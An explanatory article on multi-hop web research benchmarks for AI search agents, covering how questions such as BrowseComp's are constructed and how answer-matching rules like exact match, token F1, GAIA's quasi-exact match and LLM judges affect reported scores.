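# Benchmarks for multi-hop web research by AI agents: how answer matching and tolerance of format shape the scores

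## What is a multi-hop research benchmark, and what does its score count?

A multi-hop research benchmark is a set of questions for testing AI systems that search the web. Each question has a short answer, such as a name or a date, but finding it requires joining facts from several pages. Each step from one fact to the next is a "hop". The score is the percentage of questions for which the system's answer matches the stored one. AI companies publish these scores when they release a model, and researchers use them to judge whether a new way of training search systems works.

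An invented example of a three-hop question is "On what date did the first public library open in the birthplace of the designer of the Harrow Point lighthouse?" The hops lead from the lighthouse to its designer, from the designer to the town where they were born, and from the town to its library. The stored answer is "4 May 1894".

An AI system might start by searching for the lighthouse. A tourist page credits the building to Thomas Arkle, so the system looks for his birthplace, but learns from a trade directory that he was only the building contractor. It searches again and finds a heritage register that names Edwin Sorley as the designer and an obituary that says he was born in the town of Kelsby. A local history page dates the Kelsby library to 1892, but a newspaper report from that year describes masons laying the foundation stone, and a later issue covers the opening on 4 May 1894.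 The system replies "May 4th, 1894". A program that requires the reply to match the reference answer character for character will mark it wrong, though a human marker would readily accept it.

A search agent, also called a deep research agent, is a language model that works like this, searching and reading over many steps before it answers. *ARBOR* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the work as a loop of rewriting queries, retrieving evidence, filtering it and combining it into an answer. Google's *Build with Gemini Deep Research* adds that after reading, the agent identifies gaps in what it knows and searches again, as it did when it went back from Arkle to the heritage register. The software around the model, called the harness, includes the tools for searching and opening pages, the prompts, the limits on steps, the rules for retrying, and some way to handle a long search that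 produces more text than the model can take in at once.

The stored answer is called the reference answer, and the scorer is the program, model or person that decides whether the agent's reply counts as correct. A language model in that role is an LLM judge. A scorer makes a false rejection when it marks a right answer wrong, as the string-comparing program did with "May 4th, 1894". It makes a false acceptance when it marks a wrong answer right. For example, if the agent had misread the newspaper and replied "14 May 1894", a program that only checks whether the reply contains the reference answer would find "4 May 1894" there and accept the reply.

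The score, then, is the share of answers that the scorer accepted, which can differ from the share that were right. If *p* is the share of right answers, *r* the fraction of right answers that the scorer rejects, and *a* the fraction of wrong answers that it accepts, then

score = *p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*a*.

If a scorer misjudges 5% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, an agent that gets 90% of its answers right scores 86%, because there are many right answers to reject and few wrong ones to accept. An agent that gets 10% right scores 14%, so the true gap of 80 points shrinks to 72. At 50%, the two kinds of error cancel and the score is correct, although 5% of the individual marks are wrong. These figures assume that the reference answers are correct, which is not always so.

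### The main benchmarks

Four older tests draw their questions from Wikipedia. Most questions in HotpotQA require a fact from each of two articles. 2WikiMultiHopQA combines articles with Wikidata, Wikipedia's companion database, while MuSiQue chains together two to four simpler questions. Bamboogle has 125 hand-written questions. All four are weak tests of a strong agent because a model may simply remember the answer. Language models are trained extensively on Wikipedia, as *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) points out about HotpotQA.

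Researchers now use these sets mostly to train and compare small agents, for which the questions are still hard enough. Liu and colleagues trained versions of the open model Qwen3 with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model; the largest models have a trillion or more). With an LLM judge as scorer, their best 14-billion-parameter agent reached 78.6% on Bamboogle but only 31.6% on MuSiQue. On HotpotQA, their 8-billion-parameter agent scored 62.9% with the judge and 47.8% under a stricter rule that requires the answer to equal the reference answer after minor clean-up. Neither score can be taken as the share of right answers.

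GAIA is a broader test for general-purpose assistants. Its questions mix web search with other work, such as reading an attached file, but they too end in a short answer. In June 2026, the *Provider: Google* page of Princeton University's agent leaderboard listed Gemini 3.5 Flash at 79.2% on GAIA, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 76.2%, and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro at 52.5%.

Companies and developers of larger search agents mostly quote tests whose answers are harder to find by searching. The best known is BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in April 2025. BrowseComp-ZH is its counterpart for the Chinese-language web. The xbench-DeepSearch questions are also in Chinese and require an agent to plan, search, reason and summarize. Seal-0 is difficult in a different way because web searches for its questions return conflicting, noisy or unhelpful pages, so the agent has to work out which to believe.

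Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Bathys*, used all four benchmarks to evaluate their two search agents, and compiled other developers' results alongside in November 2026. The benchmarks differ a good deal in size, so a single question affects some scores more than others. On xbench-DeepSearch, one question changes the score by one percentage point.

| Benchmark | Questions | Worth of one question | Highest score listed in *Bathys* |
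|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 1,266 | 0.08 points | 84.7% (Claude Sonnet 5) |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 289 | 0.35 points | 85.5% (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) |
| xbench-DeepSearch (October 2025 set) | 100 | 1 point | 90.0% (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) |
| Seal-0 | 111 | 0.9 points | 65.8% (Bathys 27B) |

### How BrowseComp works

Chen, Ma and colleagues describe BrowseComp as 1,266 fact-seeking questions that are deliberately difficult for both people and language models, with answers short enough to check by simple matching. The original dataset contains only questions and answers, not the pages that support them. OpenAI distributes it encrypted, which gives some protection against leakage, where test questions or answers appear in a model's training data or on pages that an agent can reach.

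The UK government maintains its own version of the test in a public collection of AI evaluations. The documentation, Inspect Evals' *BrowseComp*, gives a sample question that is not in the real set. It asks for a 1995 film. To find it, an agent has to identify the player who scored the last goal for the winners of the 1998 World Cup, then the actress he married two years later, and then look through her films. The answer is a French title, *La nouvelle tribu*. An agent could reasonably reply with an English translation, and the grader would have to accept or reject it.

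In this version, an LLM judge compares each reply with the reference answer and marks it correct or incorrect, with no partial credit. The score is the share of answers marked correct. The model under test judges its own answers unless the user names another judge. Chen, Ma and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the judge, while Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 names Claude Opus 4.7. Two BrowseComp scores may therefore come from different judges even when the questions are identical.

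The agent must also state its confidence in each answer as a percentage. The testers use this to calculate a calibration error, which is roughly how far the stated confidence lies from the actual success rate. Inspect Evals compared some reruns with OpenAI's original results, and the accuracies agreed closely. OpenAI had reported 0.6% for GPT-4o without browsing and 9.9% for o1, an early reasoning model. The reruns gave 0.9% and 10%, though the o1 rerun covered only the first 100 questions. The calibration errors differed much more. For o1, OpenAI reported 65% and the rerun gave 48%. OpenAI had not published its formula, so the reruns used a standard one, which may explain some of the gap.

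In a live web test, the search engine affects the score as well as the model. Chen, Ma and colleagues built BrowseComp-Plus to separate the two. They kept 830 BrowseComp questions for which people had verified supporting documents, and replaced the web with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. Then they ran the same models with different search tools, keeping the questions and judge the same. GPT-5 scored 55.9% with BM25, a classic method that ranks documents by the words they share with the query, and 70.1% with a neural search model that compares meanings. The same change raised GPT-4.1's score from 14.6% to 35.4%. These are 2025 models and the absolute numbers are out of date, but the experiment is still the clearest evidence that a score measures a model and its search tools together.

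Retries also affect what the score counts. In the main *Bathys* results, the agent answers once, and the same model then checks whether its own search record supports the answer. If the check fails, the agent tries again, and the first answer to pass goes to the scorer, so one scored answer can follow several attempts. Chen, Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this and treat their numbers as measurements of the model and harness combined. They consider comparisons meaningful only when the components around the model stay fixed, and very few published comparisons meet that standard.

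### Current scores

The best BrowseComp scores are now above 90%. The *Bathys* list has five models between 83% and 85%, but several higher results had already appeared when that paper came out. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 91.5% for that model. Two Chinese developers have since reported slightly higher scores, according to the *BrowseComp* page on LLM Reference, a site that collects published scores.

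| Model | Score | Who measured it | Date (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 92.1% | Moonshot, via LLM Reference | October |
| LongCat-2.5 | 91.9% | Meituan, via LLM Reference | November |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% | OpenAI | September |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.8% | Anthropic | July |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4% | OpenAI, via LLM Reference | July |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.4% | Anthropic | by July |

Every figure in the table comes from the company that made the model, and the test conditions differ. OpenAI reports the highest score across all reasoning-effort settings, which control how much reasoning the model may do before it acts. Moonshot capped the search at 500 steps, while Meituan allowed 1,024 rounds in its own harness, which included a verification step. The set-up can change even a single model's score by about a point. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 scored 91.2% when the harness compressed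 its history during long searches and 90.4% when it did not.

Using several agents at once raises scores further. For Claude Opus 4.8, Steel.dev's *BrowseComp*, another score tracker, lists 84.3% as a single agent and 88.5% in a multi-agent configuration. Anthropic reports 93.6% for a team of ten Claude Opus 5 agents working on each question together, about three points more than the best single agent in the same experiment. That experiment used a pre-release configuration, and Anthropic recommends reading the numbers as relative. Anthropic also scanned these runs for leaked answers and counted any flagged problem as incorrect, even if the reply matched the reference answer.

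Some of the newest models have no BrowseComp score in their makers' main results. Google DeepMind's results table for Gemini 4 omits the benchmark, though Google reported 85.9% for the earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to Steel.dev. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 has no BrowseComp section either. Neither company gives a reason in these documents. One possible reason, though this is a guess, is that scores are already so high that the companies would learn little from the test.

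The margins at the top are thin. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 1.7 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, a difference of about 22 questions out of 1,266. GPT-6 Astra's 91.5% on the full set means the scorer rejected roughly 108 answers. If it wrongly rejected 2% of the right answers and made no other mistakes, about 24 of those 108 were right, which is more than the gap between the first and fifth models in the table.

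## How are the questions built so that answers are hard to find and easy to check?

In forward composition, question writers take a simple question, use its answer as the starting point of another, and continue until the chain is long enough. The Harrow Point question is built this way, as are the questions in MuSiQue. In inverted construction, which BrowseComp and BrowseComp-ZH use, writers start with the answer and add clues until no other answer fits them.

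### Forward composition

Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) built *MuSiQue* from single-hop questions, each with a paragraph that answers it, taken from five existing datasets based on Wikipedia. Their program joined two questions if they relied on different paragraphs and the answer to one was a named entity that the other mentioned. In one example, the joined question asks for the currency of the place where Billy Giles died. He died in Belfast, Belfast is in Northern Ireland, and Northern Ireland uses the pound sterling. Crowd workers wrote the final wording and threw out the 8% of pairs in which the shared name referred to two different things.

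A model may be able to answer a multi-hop question without following every step. One HotpotQA question asks for the famous satirical novel by the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect*. The intended route is to identify the author, Kurt Vonnegut, and then his novel. But the paragraphs supplied with the question mention only one person best known for a satirical novel, so a model can find the answer without knowing who wrote *Armageddon in Retrospect*.

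Trivedi and colleagues use probabilities to describe the problem. If a model gets each hop right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes a chain of *k* hops with probability at most *p*ᵏ, which falls as the chain gets longer. Its probability *r* of answering the last question alone, skipping the earlier hops, stays the same however long the chain is. With *p* = 0.9 and four hops, the full route works about 66% of the time, so a shortcut that works 70% of the time succeeds more often. A builder who wants to test the whole chain needs *r* to be smaller than *p*ᵏ.

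To check that each later question depended on the earlier answer, the dataset's builders removed that answer from the question and had trained models try it anyway. For example, "When did Napoleon occupy Vienna?" loses the word "Vienna". If the models still found the right answer, the builders rejected the pair. They also tested the models on each opening question without its paragraph, to catch those the models could answer from memory. Of the later questions, 26.5% passed, as did 74.5% of the opening questions.

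Even this filter depended on how strictly the builders compared answers. They used token F1, which scores word overlap from 0 to 1, because a model often gives the right answer in slightly different words. "President Barack Obama" scores 0.8 against "Barack Obama". They chose their cut-offs by looking at sample answers, and other cut-offs would have produced a larger dataset with more shortcuts or a smaller one with fewer.

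The resulting dataset has about 25,000 questions. A model limited to single-hop reasoning scored about 30 points lower on them than on comparable datasets. However, the filter is a weaker guarantee now because it used small models from around 2020, which had memorized far less than today's models.

*ConRAG* (2026) explains that 2WikiMultiHopQA hides the middle step in some questions by merging two relations into one, using a set of 28 logical rules. For example, a father's father becomes a "paternal grandfather", so the question doesn't mention the father. Trivedi and colleagues object that a large model can easily learn such a small set of hand-written rules.

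People can also build the chains by hand. For *LakeQA*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked annotators to build them from about 40 million files from Wikipedia and the US government's open data site. One example starts with Clinton Hill, a neighborhood in Brooklyn. The agent has to find the neighborhoods that border it, list their elementary schools, keep those with small classes, and pick the one with the fewest violent incidents. The annotators then reworded each question so that it did not reveal the file names. The incident records have "vadir" in their name, for instance, so the question refers to violent incidents in New York City public schools instead. An average task draws on 13 documents, and at least four people reviewed each task.

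### Inverted construction

The currency question names Billy Giles, so an agent can search for him and follow the chain, but an inverted question may name nobody. According to Wang and colleagues, the BrowseComp writers started with a known fact and added conditions until it was the only solution. For example, a writer who starts from the invented Edwin Sorley might ask which lighthouse designer came from a small market town, trained as a bridge engineer, and died in the same year as his only daughter. Each condition fits many people, and no web page is likely to list everyone who meets all of them. But once an agent has Sorley's name, an obituary may be enough to confirm all the conditions.

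The conditions in such a question can form a chain or be independent of each other. The Korean test *K-BrowseComp* (2026) separates multi-hop questions in the narrow sense, where the agent needs one finding to look up the next, from "parallel-branching" questions, where the agent has to find the one thing that meets several independent conditions. Questions of either kind must have at least four steps or conditions. Both kinds are multi-hop in the broader sense of joining facts from several sources.

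BrowseComp's question writers also had to show that their questions were hard. They ran up to five simple searches to make sure the answer did not turn up directly, and checked that leading models of the time could not find it. If another person could find the answer within 10 minutes, the writer added conditions to the question.

*BrowseComp-ZH* (Zhou, Leon et al., 2025) describes the same process more fully. Ten contributors with master's degrees or doctorates chose objective, specific facts as answers, then wrote questions that usually combined at least two types of condition, such as a time and a place. They searched for each question with three sets of keywords on each of three search engines, and revised the question if the answer appeared on the first page of results for any search. This produced 480 questions. The contributors then tried to answer one another's questions using only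 search engines, and dropped 76 that someone had solved within 10 minutes.

Zhou and colleagues then checked whether each of the remaining 404 questions, which had passed the difficulty check, had only one answer. Several AI systems, including OpenAI's research agent and Gemini 2.5 Pro, attempted the questions, and people examined every answer that differed from the intended one. In 115 cases, more than a quarter of the total, another answer also met all the conditions, so the researchers removed the question, leaving 289. The question writers had intended each question to have a single answer, but a writer who starts from the answer knows only that it fits and cannot easily tell whether other answers do too.

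Questions also become easier over time, as the current BrowseComp scores show. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tries to keep its questions hard by basing at least one clue in each on a fact from the past 90 days, which a model is unlikely to remember from training. Three annotators also attempt each question, and it is dropped if any of them solves it within 30 minutes.

### The Bathys pipeline, step by step

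Training a search agent takes many more questions than testing one, so developers increasingly have language models write and check them. *Iris* (2026) tests each question twice. A model must first fail to answer it from memory, which shows that it is not too easy, and then answer it correctly when given the supporting evidence, which shows that it is solvable. This should also remove some questions with wrong or ambiguous answers. But the evidence was gathered around the intended answer, so the tests could miss another answer that fits the question but appears only on other pages.

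For the pipeline behind the Bathys agents, Chen, Yuan and colleagues took the method from *Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026) and used it to make training questions rather than a benchmark. In their example, the solver must find the release year of a film whose cast includes the actors who played Ivan Locke in *Locke*, Winston Churchill in *Darkest Hour*, and Charlie Croker in *The Italian Job* (1969).

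An agent has to work out that the actors are Tom Hardy, Gary Oldman and Michael Caine, then compare their films. Only *The Dark Knight Rises* has all three, so the answer is 2012. The pipeline works in the opposite direction. It picks the film and the fact to ask for, confirms the answer, and discards targets that are too easy to identify without a search. Then it looks for three or four people or things connected to the target to use as clues.

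Let *C*₁, *C*₂ and *C*₃ be the sets of films in which Hardy, Oldman and Caine appear, and let *f* turn a film into its release year. The clues must meet two conditions:

|*f*(*C*ᵢ ∩ *C*ⱼ)| ≥ 2 for every pair of clues *i* and *j*

*C*₁ ∩ *C*₂ ∩ *C*₃ = {*The Dark Knight Rises*}

The condition on pairs requires any two actors to share films from at least two different years, so an agent can't settle the answer with only two of the clues. Hardy and Oldman were also in *Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy* (2011), Hardy and Caine in *Inception* (2010), and Oldman and Caine in *Batman Begins* (2005). The rule counts years rather than films because an agent could pick the wrong film from the right year and still give the right answer. For example, Hardy and Oldman also appeared together in *Lawless*, which came out in 2012 as well. Pang and colleagues require only that each clue alone leave several candidates,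 so two clues might be enough to settle the answer.

The condition on all three actors prevents a second right answer. If another film had the same three actors and came out in a different year, an agent could reasonably give that year instead.

The pair condition makes skipping a clue risky, but an agent could still guess correctly. An agent that ignored the clue about Caine would be choosing among a few films, two of them from 2012.

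The clues are still easy to look up at this point. The pipeline next searches outward from each actor for related people, works, dates and places, and records a source for each fact. From these it writes a complete version of the question that leaves out only the target, the answer and any name that would reveal them. It then blurs this version, first by replacing specific names at the outer ends of the clues with broader descriptions, then by loosening other details, for example by turning an exact date into a range.

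In an invented example of blurring, the clue about Charlie Croker could become "an actor who led a gang of thieves in a British film of the late 1960s". That fits both Caine and Stanley Baker, who was in *Robbery* (1967). The question still has only one answer, because Baker died before Hardy was born and could not have made a film with him. But the agent cannot tell from this clue alone which actor is meant, so it must consider both until the other clues rule one out.

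Pang and colleagues see this as the main source of difficulty. In their questions, the clues together must identify the target, but a single step can have several solutions. The builder already knows the target and the route, so the question is easy to write and check. The solver has to keep several possibilities open and test them against clues from elsewhere in the question. Pang and colleagues also add clues that fit many candidates, simply to prompt unhelpful searches.

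Too little blurring leaves the question easy, and too much allows other answers. Two AI agents with web access check for these problems separately. The difficulty agent sees only the question and tries it repeatedly with fixed tools and a fixed budget. The question passes if the agent solves it less often than a set threshold. Because a broken question is also hard to solve, the pipeline also requires a solution backed by evidence. *Glasseek* instead tests difficulty by how many rounds of tool use a correct solution takes.

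The uniqueness agent tries to solve the question and looks for rival answers before it sees the reference answer, because an agent that had already seen the answer might only look for support for it. It then reviews the evidence. The pipeline also repeats the check on pairs of clues using only the information in the blurred question, since the blurring may have changed which films fit.

If a question fails, the pipeline weakens clues that give too much away, restores facts that rule out other answers, and reruns all the checks. If the question still fails after a limited number of repairs, the pipeline discards it. No person has to approve each question, so the result depends on how well the two agents search.

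### How BrowseComp-Plus added the evidence

BrowseComp doesn't include the web pages that support its answers, so Chen, Ma and colleagues had to find some to build BrowseComp-Plus. They gave OpenAI's o3 model each question and its answer, and asked it to search the web for evidence and list the supporting page for each clue. Knowing the answer makes this much easier than solving the question, but many questions were still dropped.

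| Stage | Questions left | Why questions dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Original BrowseComp | 1,266 | |
| o3 searches for evidence | 1,142 | No usable evidence from o3 for 124 |
| Software downloads the pages | 1,005 | At least one page unavailable for 137 |
| People check the evidence | 830 | Mostly evidence that people could not complete |

Fourteen university students spent over 400 hours checking the 1,005 questions, or roughly 24 minutes per question. They had to mark the exact passage that supported each clue and confirm that the passages together answered the whole question. If anything was missing, they searched for at least 20 minutes before giving up. When they checked samples of one another's work, they agreed more than 80% of the time on average. They also excluded 42 questions that depended on distances in Google Maps, and a smaller number with ambiguous or faulty answers.

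The 436 missing questions, about a third of BrowseComp, include many whose evidence was hard to find or download even for someone who knew the answer, so the remaining 830 may be somewhat easier than the full set.

A collection that held only the right pages would make searching too easy, so the builders added misleading ones. GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler queries, and a Google search for each returned up to 100 results. These pages tend to match one clue but not the rest. After the builders removed duplicates, the collection had 100,195 documents. Each question has an average of 6.1 documents with evidence and 76 misleading ones.

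The students also labeled "gold" documents, the ones that give the final answer. Each question has 2.9 of them on average. The students judged whether a reader could get the answer from each page. Having a program search for the reference answer as a string would have been quicker, but it would have missed many of the right pages. For example, if a question asks how many publications an author has and the reference answer is "7", the author's website may list all seven without containing the character "7". Other pages write a date in a different format or paraphrase a name. String matching would also have labeled the many irrelevant pages that contain a "7". The same problem arises when a scorer compares an agent's reply with the reference answer.

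Chen, Ma and colleagues tested whether the answers are easy to check by giving GPT-4.1 all the supporting documents for each question. It answered 93.5% correctly, against 35.4% when it had to search for the documents with the better tool. People reviewed the 6.5% it got wrong and found that the documents did support the correct answers, so the errors were the model's. Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, rose from 10.4% with search to 83.3% with the documents. For these two models, nearly all the difficulty lay in finding the right pages.

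### What the design assumes

Each question needs one short answer that does not change, as *K-BrowseComp* states. A short answer is quick to compare with the reference answer, while an essay would take a long time to read. A stable answer lets developers reuse the question for years. The opening date of the Kelsby library would work as an answer, but the number of books it holds would not, because a correct reply next year might differ from the reference answer.

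Builders can make an answer short and can usually choose one that is stable, but they can never fully confirm that it is the only one. One other valid answer is enough to disprove uniqueness, and ruling that out would mean checking everything that might fit. In practice, builders check the candidates they have, which for BrowseComp-ZH and LiveBrowseComp were answers that several AI models had proposed. Chen, Yuan and colleagues claim uniqueness only "within the inspected candidate scope". Obscure targets make uniqueness harder to confirm, because the pages that would reveal a second answer are also difficult to find.

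A stronger agent may therefore find a valid answer that none of the checkers found. A reply that differs from the reference answer could be a mistake, the expected answer in another form, or a second right answer that the builders missed. The scorer often has only the reference answer to tell these cases apart.

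## By what rules is an answer marked right or wrong?

A search agent's response can run to several paragraphs, while the reference answer is usually a few words. The scorer therefore extracts the final answer from the response, then compares it with the reference answer. A right answer can be marked wrong at either step, and researchers often change one or both steps when they reuse a benchmark.

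### Extracting the final answer

Many developers have the agent label its own answer, so that a program can keep only what follows the label. Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023) told the systems they tested in *GAIA* to finish with "FINAL ANSWER", followed by a number, a few words or a comma-separated list. Unless the question asked for something else, numbers had to come without commas or units, and names without articles or abbreviations. An agent that follows these rules writes "90" and not "90 patients", which is easier to compare with the correct answer. Models as strong as GPT-4 had little trouble with the format.

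Other formats work similarly. In *Beneficial Reasoning Behaviors in Agentic Search and Effective Post-Training to Obtain Them*, Jin, Paladugu and Xiong (2025) have their agents put a short answer, without justification, between a pair of tags. BrowseComp's template has separate lines for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence percentage, according to the documentation of EvalScope, a toolkit for running AI tests. For BrowseComp-Plus, Chen, Ma and colleagues also asked agents to cite their sources in the final answer. That let them measure citation quality, but it can leave a source number next to the answer, which a simple program would treat as part of the answer.

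If the agent doesn't label its answer, an LLM judge can look for it. The BrowseComp prompt, reprinted in *ToolAnchor* (2026), requires the judge to copy out the final exact answer, or write "None" if the response doesn't contain one. This works well for untidy responses. But the judge has already read the reference answer by then, so if a response mentions several candidates, the judge may pick the one that matches.

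A program then has to read the judge's verdict, and this step can also fail. *UniCoRn* (2026) slightly rewords the BrowseComp-Plus prompt because the judge, a Qwen model, did not always produce the yes-or-no line that the program needed. In *LiveBrowseComp*, the program retries an unreadable verdict up to five times and then marks the answer incorrect, so an agent could lose a mark because of the judge's formatting even if its answer was correct.

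### Exact match

The oldest rule for the comparison step is exact match, which accepts an answer only if it is identical to the reference answer after some clean-up. The code of llmp, a small Python library, shows the usual steps:

1. Change all letters to lower case.
2. Delete punctuation.
3. Delete the words "a", "an" and "the".
4. Reduce each run of spaces to a single space.

If *N* stands for this clean-up, *a* for the agent's answer and *r* for the reference answer, then

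EM(*a*, *r*) = 1 if *N*(*a*) = *N*(*r*), and 0 otherwise.

Where a question has several reference answers, the scorer accepts a match with any of them.

After the clean-up, "The Kelsby Library." matches "kelsby library". The dates in the Harrow Point example still don't match, because "May 4th, 1894" becomes "may 4th 1894" and the reference answer becomes "4 may 1894".

The clean-up can remove differences that matter, which makes exact match too lenient in some cases, although people usually think of it as too strict. The code deletes minus signs and decimal points, so "3.5" becomes "35" and a scorer using it would accept an answer ten times too large. It also treats the "A" in "Vitamin A" as an article and removes it, so an agent that answers just "vitamin" is marked right. But the code deletes only basic keyboard punctuation, so a range of years written with a long dash does not match the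 same range written with a hyphen.

Exact match takes very little compute and gives the same result every time. *Long-Context Reasoning Through Proxy-Based Chain-of-Thought Tuning* (Li, Saparina and colleagues, 2026) uses it to report results on SciTrek, a set of questions about collections of scientific articles. EvalScope offers exact match as the alternative to an LLM judge for BrowseComp, so two people can run the same questions in the same toolkit and mark the answers by very different rules.

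### Token F1

Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. After the same clean-up, the scorer counts the words that the answer and the reference answer have in common, then calculates two fractions:

precision = shared words ÷ words in the answer

recall = shared words ÷ words in the reference answer

F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference answer is "University of Cape Town" and the agent replies "Cape Town University". All three words of the reply are in the reference answer, so precision is 3/3. The reply contains three of the reference answer's four words, so recall is 3/4. F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.75 ÷ 1.75, or about 0.86, while exact match gives 0.

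Scoring by shared words is often a sensible compromise for names, but it works badly when most of the meaning depends on one word. If the reference answer is "4 May 1894", the right answer "May 4th, 1894" and the wrong answer "14 May 1894" each share two words out of three with it, so both get 0.67. The rule also ignores word order and cannot recognize synonyms.

A benchmark's F1 score is an average over its questions, so it does not give the share of right answers. An average of 0.6 could mean that 60 answers out of 100 were perfect and the other 40 had nothing in common with the reference answers, or that all 100 partly overlapped with them.

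*Memento* (2025), which describes a search agent that learns from a store of past cases, reports F1 scores for several datasets on the grounds that exact match overlooks the many ways to phrase an answer. It also reports marks from an LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini. Partial credit is also useful in training, where a model learns little from a long run of zero scores. Li and colleagues rewarded their models with the sum of F1 and exact match. A perfect answer earns 2, and "Cape Town University" would earn 0.86. But the wrong date and the right date in another format would both earn 0.67, so this reward would not teach a model to prefer the second.

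### Substring match

Substring match accepts any response that contains the reference answer. Extraction matters less here because the scorer can search the whole response. An agent isn't penalized for writing a full sentence or for adding more names. If the reference answer is "Edwin Sorley", a response that lists him along with every other lighthouse designer in the country is marked right.

Most versions of substring matching compare characters, so a response of "14 May 1894" can match a reference answer of "4 May 1894". Short numbers are most prone to this error. A reference answer of "7" matches any response that mentions the year 1977. Comparing whole words would prevent both mistakes, but it would still accept a response that mentions the right answer and then rejects it.

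The looser function in llmp accepts a response that contains the reference answer or is contained in it. This helps when an agent gives only a surname, such as "Sorley" for "Edwin Sorley", but the function would also accept "Edwin" or even "win".

### GAIA's quasi-exact match

Mialon and colleagues call their rule "quasi exact match". It treats numbers, lists and strings (any other text) differently, and the reference answer decides which treatment applies. Hugging Face, the site that hosts the benchmark, publishes the scoring code, which works as follows:

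1. If the reference answer is a number, the code deletes dollar signs, percent signs and commas from the agent's answer and tries to read what remains as a number. The two numbers must be equal. If the remainder is not a number, the answer is wrong.
2. If the reference answer is not a number but contains a comma or semicolon, the code treats it as a list. It splits both answers at every comma and semicolon, checks that they have the same number of items, and compares the items in order. Numbers follow the number rule. Other items lose their spaces and capital letters but keep their punctuation.
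3. If the reference answer is anything else, the code deletes all spaces and punctuation from both answers and changes them to lower case. The results must be identical.

If the reference answer is 90, GAIA's scoring code accepts "90", "90.0" and "$90", but not "ninety" or "90 patients". A sample question from Mialon and colleagues asks how many patients a clinical trial enrolled. One of the agents trained by Jin and colleagues answered it in a full sentence ending in "90 patients", and they list the response as correct. GAIA's code would reject the response because it cannot convert the sentence to a number.

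The number rule can also be less strict than the question's format instructions. Another printed sample requires a percentage above or below a standard, with a plus or minus sign, and the reference answer is "+4.6". The code reads this as the number 4.6, so it accepts an answer with no sign.

Lists cause more trouble. An answer with the right items in a different order is marked wrong. A place name such as "Kelsby, Northmoor" counts as a list of two because of its comma, so "Kelsby" alone would be marked wrong. In a third sample question, the agent must give an astronaut's name and a number of minutes, separated by a semicolon, with commas as thousands separators. The reference answer is "White; 5876", without the comma. If an agent follows the instruction and writes "White; 5,876", the code splits this into three items and marks it wrong because the reference answer has two.

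For strings, the code deletes spaces so that "sea gull" will match "seagull", as a comment in it explains. In a discussion on the site titled *Mistake in gaia's scoring function*, the user amedhat objected that a sentence with its spaces in the wrong places would also count as correct. The maintainers replied that this does not matter for GAIA's questions because their answers are short phrases, not sentences. That seems right, since an agent is very unlikely to produce all the right letters in the right order without knowing the answer.

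Exact match usually ignores articles, but GAIA's scoring code keeps them, so "the seagull" does not match "seagull". *Memento* reports GAIA scores under what it calls the leaderboard's exact-match metric, but describes a clean-up that removes articles.

Other researchers have replaced the rule or added to it, so readers can't tell from the benchmark's name how strictly answers were marked. *gaia*, part of the evaluation software from Stanford's Hazy Research group, first tries an exact match on cleaned-up answers, then falls back on a language model. In *DAGent*, Liu, Sun and Tan (2026) use an LLM judge to decide whether the two answers are equivalent. They say they did this to give all three of their benchmarks the same kind of scorer. *ToolAnchor* uses the same judge prompt and describes it as GAIA's official one, although the official scorer is the code on Hugging Face.

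The official rule is less harsh in practice than these examples suggest, because agents know the required format in advance. GAIA's public leaderboard still uses quasi-exact match, and one entry from June 2026 scored 93.36% on the test questions. The rule therefore rejected correct answers from that system on at most 6.64% of the questions.

### LLM judges

To use an LLM judge, a program inserts the question, the reference answer and the agent's response into a standard prompt, sends it to a language model, and reads the verdict from the reply. The rule for comparing answers is written in the prompt in ordinary English or Chinese, so changing a few words can change which answers pass.

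A language model used as a judge can recognize an alias, a translation or a date in another format without anyone having listed it. Mialon and colleagues decided against this approach for GAIA in 2023. They argued that the judge usually has to be more capable than the system it marks, and that its faults are not always obvious and can make the results subtly wrong. An unexpected mark from GAIA's code is easy to trace to a line of the code, while the only available account of a judge's mark is the judge's own explanation.

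The BrowseComp grading prompt tells the judge to extract one final answer, explain whether it differs meaningfully from the reference answer, and reply "yes" or "no". The judge should reply "no" if there is any inconsistency or ambiguity. It must not try to solve the question or argue for a different answer. This keeps the judge from replacing the reference answer with its own, but it also means that a second valid answer is marked wrong.

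For numerical questions, the prompt allows "a small margin of error" but doesn't specify its size. An answer of 410 meters might reasonably pass when the reference answer is 412. It is less clear whether the judge should accept an answer of eight when an author has seven publications.

The Chinese prompt for xbench-DeepSearch and its close English counterpart in *EvoBrowseComp* (2026) have the same structure. The judge extracts a final answer, or records that there is none, and checks only for a substantial difference from the reference answer.

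BrowseComp-Plus uses a slightly more tolerant version of the judge prompt. As *CORE* (2026) reprints it, the judge should accept variations in wording, and answers that are more precise or more verbose than the reference answer, if the extra details are correct. That condition is hard to apply because the judge normally receives only the question, the response and the reference answer, and the prompt still forbids it to work on the problem. If the reference answer is "Edwin Sorley" and the agent writes "Edwin Sorley, who trained in Leeds", the judge can check the detail about Leeds only against its own memory.

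Researchers who report BrowseComp-Plus scores do not all use the same judge or give it the same prompt. *ContextBudget* (2026) uses a prompt with two instructions: extract the final answer, then decide whether it is equivalent to the reference answer. The prompt that Liu, Sun and Tan print is much longer.

| Paper | Judge | Wording of the BrowseComp-Plus prompt |
|---|---|---|
| *CORE* | GPT-5.5 | Accepts variations in wording and correct extra detail |
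| *ContextBudget* | Qwen3-32B | Shortened to two instructions; accepts correct extra detail |
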